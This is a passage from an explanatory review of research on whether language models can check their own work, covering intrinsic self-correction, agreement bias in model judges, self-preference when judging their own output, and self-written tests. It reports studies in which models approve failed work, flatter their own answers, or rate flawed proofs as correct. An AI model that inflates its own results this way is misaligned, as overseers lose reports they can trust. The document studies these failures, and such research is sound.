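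The researchers then used a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers. In the first round, Claude's choices matched the rule favouring the executor in 87.9% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner, but matched the rule favouring smaller steps in only 21.1%. By Claude's judgment, then, most of the training pairs made with the smaller-steps rule had the better and worse answers reversed. Agreement with that rule later rose to about 70 to 80% as the executor improved. Agreement with the rule favouring the executor fell to about 66%, which the researchers attribute to the proposer's increasingly difficult tasks.

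## Why a model misses errors in its own work

Even when the proposer sets a sensible task and describes success correctly, the critic still has to notice when an attempt has failed. A model can miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. For example, a model that wrongly treats cobblestone as furnace fuel has no basis for rejecting a program that tries to burn it. A model may also have the knowledge but not apply it to its own text. Better instructions may bring out knowledge the model already has, but missing knowledge has to come from another source.

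Much of the evidence comes from research on intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to find and fix its own errors without outside information. In a typical experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. The model can correct a wrong answer this way, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Early tests of self-correction

By 2023, several teams had reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. In one version of the experiment, as in some of the earlier studies, the software used those answers to stop the process once the model got a question right, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With this setup, GPT-4's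 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%.

Without the correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. These figures come from a sample of 200 questions, but every model the team tested was less accurate on every benchmark after two reviews than before.

The wording of the review request also mattered. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, started at 62.0% accuracy on GSM8K. After one review, its accuracy fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. A model that could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones should not be so sensitive to wording. The model probably changed some answers because the prompt hinted that something was wrong.

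Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. In an earlier study, the task was to write text that included a list of required words, and self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A fall in accuracy does not show how often a model approves wrong work, because it may come mostly from rejecting right answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of mistake separately. They chose puzzles whose solutions a program can check:

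- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks. A "mystery" version has the same logic but disguises what the actions and objects are.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then checked it in a separate query. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, the software sent back the criticism and asked for a new solution, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program did the checking and told GPT-4 only whether each solution was right. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a checker, so the rates inside the loop may have differed.

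| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a program checking | Good solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including almost all the good solutions, so the loop continued past them and ended with a worse one. Its approval was also no evidence that a colouring was good, since it approved 4.2% of good colourings and 6.5% of bad ones. False passes were not the main problem in these tests. Blocksworld had the highest rate of them, yet it was the only task where self-checking helped, because GPT-4 also recognised most of the good plans.

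GPT-4 sometimes calculated a solution's result correctly but failed to use it, and marked the solution wrong. When it checked Game of 24 solutions that were all correct, it calculated the result as 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%.

The program's reliability mattered more than its feedback. When the team gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the original question up to 15 times, stopping when the program accepted a solution, GPT-4 solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the puzzles in the four sets. These results are close to those with feedback, and better on two sets.

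*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on when self-correction works. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they had difficulty producing that feedback themselves. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside checks or had been trained on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

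The survey also found an exception for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues noted that many real tasks cannot be divided as easily.

### What newer models can correct

More recent results are less uniformly negative. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The net effect depends on how accurate the model is to begin with:

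change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Here A is the model's accuracy before the review, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Two of Zhang's cases had the same recovery rate, 35%, but opposite results. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, despite a harm rate of 19%. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ and lost 1.1 points, with a harm rate of only 5.4%. It had so few wrong answers to correct that it needed a harm rate below about 4.2% to improve.

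A model can also approve many wrong answers in a review that leaves its score unchanged. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got 533 of 1,319 GSM8K questions right, and its review neither fixed nor spoiled any answer. It explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, and the software kept most of the others by default. At most 533 of those 869 answers were right, so the model approved at least 336 wrong ones, which is at least 43% of its failures when rounded. Zhang limited each response in this run to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), so the run tested only brief checking.

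*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer commercial models and found clear gains where answers were easy to check. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula was true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. Graph colouring is also easy to check, so GPT-4's inability to recognise good colourings was probably a weakness of that model, not a general limit of self-checking.

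The gains were much smaller on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12% of its wrong answers but changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. It still gained 2.5 points overall, but only because it had few right answers to begin with. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of about one point. On questions like these, the second answer looks more like another guess than the result of finding an error.

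Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single benchmark of reasoning tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each type of task was to check, and the types rated easier to check tended to show larger gains, with a correlation of 0.65.

Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected only 17% of its errors, while the other two corrected a share 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The paper attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. That would fit Eckhardt and Lee's account of task difficulty, since a strong model has already solved the easy problems. But the strongest model made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

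Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often check their steps without being asked. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85–95% of these rechecks confirmed what the model had already written. Most of those steps may have been right, so the figure alone doesn't show that the checks failed. To measure blind spots, researchers would need to know how many of the confirmed steps were wrong.

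Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models could avoid repeating an error once they knew an attempt had failed. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Other models graded the questions. The original model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again.

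The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But 484 of the 567 failed retries (85%) had the same kind of fault as before, and the reasoning models showed no advantage. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and some repetition is expected when one kind of fault is common. Still, these models were told which questions had failed, which a critic has to work out for itself.

### The same error in two places

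None of these experiments distinguishes very well between a model that lacks the knowledge to catch an error and one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025) separated the two in *Self-Correction Bench* by showing a model the same error in two places. In one condition, the error was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other, Tsui inserted the error into the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue.

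For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, followed by the statement that the answer is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the statement came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when the statement was in its own answer. The model had the knowledge to correct the mistake, since it did so when the mistake came from the user.

Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer / accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

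Accuracy here means how often the model reaches the right final answer. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the errors are in users' messages and 28% when the same errors are in its own answers, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to maths solutions containing real errors made by other models.

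Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words contains any information about the question, so the improvement must have come from knowledge the models already had.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models having seen few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In several common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no correction phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two of the datasets made from reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

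To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors. It had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new facts about maths.

Tsui also compared the two conditions in two small models and found a consistent difference in internal activity. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for users' messages made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly changed this part of the activity, so it seems to work differently.

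### What inserted errors cannot show

Researchers inserted the errors in this benchmark; the tested model did not make them. A model does not believe that 1 + 1 is 3 just because a researcher put those words in its output. An agent's most important shared blind spots may come from beliefs the model does hold, and changing where the error appears would not remove those blind spots.

Tsui therefore also tested models on errors they had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a minimum estimate of the share they knew how to fix. They may not have known how to fix the rest, or they may have known but failed to use that knowledge even when the errors were in a user's message.

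This result is more relevant than the 64.5% figure to a critic like Voyager's, which judges the attempt in a separate prompt and so receives it as input to respond to. Even so, the figures are not false-pass rates, because a model can notice that an answer is wrong without finding the right one.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether "Wait" would improve a working agent, because every test case contained an error. A model that abandoned every answer after "Wait" might do well on it. In ordinary use, most answers may be right, and the earlier experiments show that a hint that something is wrong can make a model change right answers to wrong ones.

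The difference between the two conditions also has more than one possible explanation. A model replying to a user starts a new turn, while a model continuing its own answer can just stop. Tsui could not vary the apparent author and the position of the error independently, so Tsui does not claim that authorship alone causes the blind spot.

Better evidence about natural errors comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The team started the proof writer's training from the verifier's weights, so the proof writer should have had much of the knowledge needed to find those flaws, although further training may have weakened that knowledge.

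The team then rewarded the proof writer for honest assessments as well as good proofs. The quality of the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how accurate and well justified the self-assessment was. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn up to 24% of the full reward by identifying its faults, but got nothing for calling it perfect. After this training, the model usually found real faults in the proofs it could not complete. The method depended on outside knowledge, because mathematicians had graded the proofs that the team first used to train the verifier.

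A model that notices an error may still fail to correct it if the faulty text remains in the context. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models find the step where their reasoning went wrong and try again from just before it. Their corrections succeeded 2.7 times as often when the text they kept was free of the error. Some of this difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easier to fix.

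### Agreement with oneself

When a model reviews its own work, it can make the same mistake twice, and the resulting agreement can look like confirmation. In the earlier example, the executor fails on 30% of tasks, and the critic approves 95% of good work and 20% of failed work. The two roles then agree on 72.5% of attempts, and 8% of accepted work is wrong. If the critic is worse at catching errors and approves 90% of failed work, agreement rises to 93.5%, but 29% of accepted work is wrong.

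Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, looked for such a relationship in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model produced something meant to meet a condition, then judged or answered it in a second prompt. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct, then answered the rewritten question. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

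The researchers adjusted the agreement rates for chance, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then compared each model's score with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This comparison used 440 pairs, each consisting of a model and a medical concept, and accounted for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions.

Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes. The regression coefficient was 1.116, so a rise of 0.1 in the agreement score went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. After the researchers allowed for results from the same model, or for the same concept, being related, the p-value was 0.036, so a link this strong would be fairly unlikely if there were no real relationship.

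The link between agreement scores and mistakes disappeared across different concepts within the same model, where the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A high agreement score on one medical concept therefore didn't help predict whether the model was more likely to make mistakes on that concept than on others. If firm false beliefs about particular concepts caused the overall pattern, one would expect some sign of the link in this comparison.

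The comparison between models is also limited because it covers only ten models, which differ in many other ways. The link became much weaker without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this test to a common medical mistake, in which a model gives sensible general advice but leaves out when to seek urgent care. They acknowledge that they did not separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes, and that an observational study cannot show that consistency causes mistakes.

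The study gives no support for treating self-agreement as a sign of reliability, but it is weak evidence that agreement makes a model worse.

### Judges that approve too much

A critic with a general tendency to say yes would wrongly pass more work even if it shared no beliefs with the executor. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found this tendency, which they call agreement bias, in multimodal models (which process images as well as text) used to judge computer-using agents. The judges saw the task and a record of the agent's screenshots and actions, then decided whether the agent had succeeded.

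The researchers compared these verdicts with those of scripts written for each benchmark, after correcting errors in some of the scripts. Two agents made about 1,300 attempts. One used Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out tasks on websites, and the other used UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for operating computers.

The table shows some of the results. The fourth column applies the formula for wrong accepted work, assuming that half the attempts fail. The last column shows the effect of a remedy in which the judge first describes what success should look like.

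| Judge | Good work approved | Failed work approved | Share of approved work that is wrong | Failed work approved with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 66% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 43% | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 20% | 13% |

GPT-5 was the best judge tested, but it approved more than a fifth of the failed attempts. In a typical mistake, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent chose the first search result without comparing prices. The judge approved the attempt and wrote a justification.

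In the remedy, the judge first describes what success would look like, having seen the task and the first screenshot but not the attempt. It then uses that description to judge the full record. This reduced false passes for every judge in the table, but the judges also rejected between 1 and 6 percentage points more of the good work. The remedy gave the judges no new facts about the task, so at least some of the false passes had come from failing to use what they already knew.

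Taking the majority of several verdicts hardly helped. On the website tasks, a typical judge gave the right verdict on failed attempts only 48% of the time. As with the software versions that Eckhardt and Lee studied, a majority vote cannot fix errors that most of the votes share.

The bias also limited how much an agent could learn from its failures. When a benchmark script was used to check whether the agent had succeeded and give it the result, its success rate on the website tasks rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds of retries. The agent soon stopped improving when an ordinary model was the judge, but gained up to 10.4 points with the remedy.

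Agreement bias also occurs when the judge and the agent use different models. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Qwen3 all approved too many attempts by agents built on other models. A preference for their own writing does not easily explain this, because the judges did not see text that the agent had written. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from how models learn from human approval, but they did not test this.

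Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had produced the website attempts, approved 45% of failed work as a judge, compared with 43% for Qwen3-32B and 60% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so it was not unusually lenient. The comparison is rough because the judges differ in ability and many of the attempts came from the other agent. To isolate the effect of a shared model, researchers would have to compare equally capable judges on the same failures, with only some of the judges using the agent's model.

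## Do model judges favour their own output?

A judge shows self-preference when it overrates its own output but not other models' output. A judge that approves all models' output too readily has agreement bias instead.

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's, but a strong model may do this because its answers are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also put Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower, so it may have favoured itself despite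 the low rate.

### Separating favour from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality by using a gold judgment, an independent verdict that stands in for the true quality of an answer. A judge's self-preference is then

win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgment gives them

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, if anything, undervalued its own answers when it compared them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgment gave them a win rate of 54.5%, so its self-preference was 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead would suggest a slight self-preference, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

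The gold judgment was the combined vote of three other language models. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. A self-preference of two or three points could still come from errors in the gold judgment.

The measure also counts poor judging as bias. A judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate. If they deserve to win only 10% of the time, it scores +40 points without favouring them. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored +41.7 points, while the 14B version scored +2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference, but the smallest model may have been guessing.

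Ansari and colleagues compared judges with each other instead. For each answer, they averaged the ranks given by the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it. If the outside judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2 places.

All eight judges were biased towards their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The largest bias was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its win rates imply that it placed its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth. A random ranking would put them at 4.5 on average, so guessing can't explain the gap. Opus 5's bias was only 0.97, but the other judges already placed its answers about second, so it had little room to rank them higher. In a separate test on simulated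 patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

A rank difference shows that the judges disagree but doesn't show which of them is right. The doctors who were to check the rankings had not finished their review, so some of the models may have ranked their own answers higher on sound medical grounds.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own news summaries, and that self-preference rose with this ability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity instead. They found that model judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did.

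Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. If the model gives every token in the text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking tokens it gave a high probability.

A shared blind spot could produce the same pattern, even if the judge has no preference for its own text.

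Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested recognition and familiarity using rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that an answer should meet. In two of their three benchmarks, software could check the criteria, so they knew which verdicts were false passes. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

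A failure is a criterion that an answer does not meet. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The table shows six of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the program should pass.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
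|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1 on this benchmark. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven had a ratio above 1, but only two by a statistically clear margin.

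The ratio compares two rates but doesn't show how high they are. Gemma 3 12B has no measurable self-preference on code, yet it passes more of its own failures than GPT-5 does.

GPT-5's ratio could be so high because a strong model's mistakes are subtle and hard for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the other model. Subtle mistakes may explain part of the ratio of 20, but probably not all of it.

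The researchers then tested whether familiarity explained the preference, using nine judges whose weights are public. For each judge, they took the quarter of all answers with the lowest perplexity, so that its own answers and other models' answers were similarly familiar. The ratio was still 1.48 on code, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore does not fully explain the preference on code, and little preference remained on the other two benchmarks.

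Each judge was asked whether it had written an answer, as a test of recognition. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) it could be due to chance. These results fit the theory that judges favour answers they recognise as their own, but a judge may instead be more likely to claim a program as its own because the program looks correct to it.

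Style also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, with little change to their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A judge does not need to know who wrote a text to prefer its style, and in the medical rankings, showing the judges the authors' names changed the average bias by less than a tenth of a place. (Names can matter in other settings, since Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a false identity can change which option a model favours.)

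### Is it self-preference or a hard question?

A judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might have chosen another model's wrong answer instead. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted much of this confusion as self-preference.

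The control uses questions on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than a competing answer. It compares the probability that the judge chooses its own answer over the better one with the probability that it chooses another model's bad answer to the same question over the better one. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 32.9%, and other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 37.6%. It had trouble recognising the right answer but showed no preference for its own.

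Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, mostly using models from 2024. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported. About half of the individual tests still showed statistically significant self-preference.

In the news-summary test behind the recognition theory, the preference for a model's own output reversed. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 chose its own worse summary with a probability of 49%, compared with 67% for other models' worse summaries. The sample was only 59 summaries, and another model decided which ones were worse, but the other set of articles and GPT-3.5 gave similar results. This experiment therefore no longer provides good evidence that models favour their own output because they recognise it.

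The control also changes the results for model size. The table shows them for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, using the answers Chen and colleagues had released.

| Size of judge | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
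| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model chose bad answers about half the time, as expected by chance, whichever model wrote them. Larger models chose bad answers less often, but they improved much less when the bad answers were their own. The 32B model chose its own worse answers about twice as often as other models'. The same trend appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the difference grew from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model.

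One weakness of the control is that the two wrong answers can differ, and a judge might prefer its own because it makes the same mistake when judging. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so the judge's agreement with its own final answer probably doesn't explain all of the remaining preference. The replacements could still differ from the judge's answers in reasoning as well as style.

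This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference, but it is less reassuring for an agent that grades its own work. The 89.6% still consists of bad answers that the judge chose, and a judge that cannot identify right answers will pass failed work whether or not it favours its own output.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked judges to choose between answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

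Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer both times. They calculated how often a judge chose its own answer under this rule, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of its pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229. It chose its own answer 19.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

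Some of these judges were too weak for their bias to mean much. When one answer was clearly better, seven of the twenty picked it less than 80% of the time, and four of those seven did little better than chance. The most accurate judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, picked the better answer 87% of the time but was still not neutral.

Yang and colleagues' baseline only partly removes general preferences for style, though they say it removes them. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target in turn, so any preference for a style cancels out. In pairs that include the judge's own answer, that answer is always the target, so a judge that writes numbered lists and prefers them in anyone's work would still appear to favour itself.

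To reduce the bias, the team had judges compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these five points won overall. This was meant to stop one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from influencing the whole verdict. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly preferred their own answers. It fell by 69.9% in one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average for the other three was below 20%. The judges still picked clearly better answers about as well as before.

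Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict is not a reliable alternative. In the same experiment, it sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high level of reasoning on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, because reasoning helped it more with other models' failures than with its own.

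### Judging one attempt at a time

In most of these experiments, the judge picks the best of several answers. An agent's critic usually sees a single attempt and has to pass or fail it, so a preference between answers affects the verdict only if that preference also changes the critic's standard for a pass.

A model may favour its own output when comparing answers but not when grading them, or the reverse. In the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. But on a scale from 0 to 5, it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, perhaps because it scores everyone strictly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose other models' answers in the equal-quality pairs, yet it passed its own failed code tests 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. Gemma 3 12B favoured its own answers in those pairs but showed no self-preference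 on code. Pombal and colleagues also found a stronger bias on IFEval when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. Results from comparisons are therefore only weak evidence of how a pass-or-fail critic will behave.

The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage*, in which Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about scans and other medical images, then collected the wrong answers. Every model judged each wrong answer as correct or incorrect, one at a time, in a fresh context and without being told which model wrote it. Both the model that wrote an answer and the other five therefore judged it, which is close to the comparison that the evidence on agreement bias lacked.

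All six models passed their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. After the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed, the odds of a false pass were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a judge's own errors as for other models' errors. At those odds, a judge that would pass half of other models' wrong answers would pass 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

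In a smaller test, Jin and colleagues found that the judges also favoured their own right answers, by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 18 points for wrong answers. The preference for their own right answers suggests that the judges favour their own output in general. The extra 7 or so points for wrong answers are consistent with shared errors, though the gap varied widely between models and was close to zero or reversed for some.

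Another result suggests shared errors. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer them again from scratch. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. The model could not have been favouring its first answer, since it did not see it. These were small models working on hard images, so the figures may not apply to stronger models or other kinds of work.

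*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used several leading models to judge answers that included their own. The failure rates showed no strong pattern of leniency towards a judge's own family of models. This is only indirect evidence about false passes, since a judge's failure rate can look normal even when it passes answers that should have failed.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that each of 85 drafts broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, and models from other families rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. The models were also given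 a specific correction to accept or reject, whereas a critic must first notice that something is wrong.

The code results show how misleading it can be to test a critic on other models' failures. Suppose GPT-5 is both executor and critic on tasks where it fails 30% of the time, and the critic approves 95% of good work. If it approved bad work at the 1.9% rate measured on unrelated models' failed code, less than 1% of the accepted work would be wrong. At the 38% rate measured on its own failures, about 15% would be. Favour for its own text may cause only part of that difference, but the same amount of bad work is accepted whatever the cause.

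## Tests a model writes for its own work

The critics described so far read an attempt and judge it. For programs, a model can instead write a test for a computer to run. The result is only partly an outside check, because the computer determines whether the program passes the test, but the test's requirements still come from the model.

Suppose the task is to count the days of leave from 3 June to 7 June, including both dates. The answer is 5. A model that overlooks "including both dates" might write a program that subtracts one date from the other and returns 4. If the model makes the same mistake when it writes the test, it will set the expected answer to 4, and the incorrect program will pass even though the computer does the subtraction and the comparison correctly.

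A test consists of an input and an expected result, and it can miss a fault because of either one. Software researchers say that a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. A test that triggers a fault also detects it if the faulty program fails the test and the correct one passes. The test that expects 4 days triggers the fault but doesn't detect it.

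### How many bugs the tests catch

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for programs the models had got wrong. The tasks came from three standard sets of Python problems with reference solutions. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when a model wrote them in a new session from the task description alone, and about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program.

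These were hard cases, because the researchers dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the program that failed the fewest for each task. A model would probably catch more of its ordinary bugs. A missed fault also doesn't always lead to a false pass. A badly written test can fail both the faulty program and the correct one, so the agent would see a failure, though for the wrong reason.

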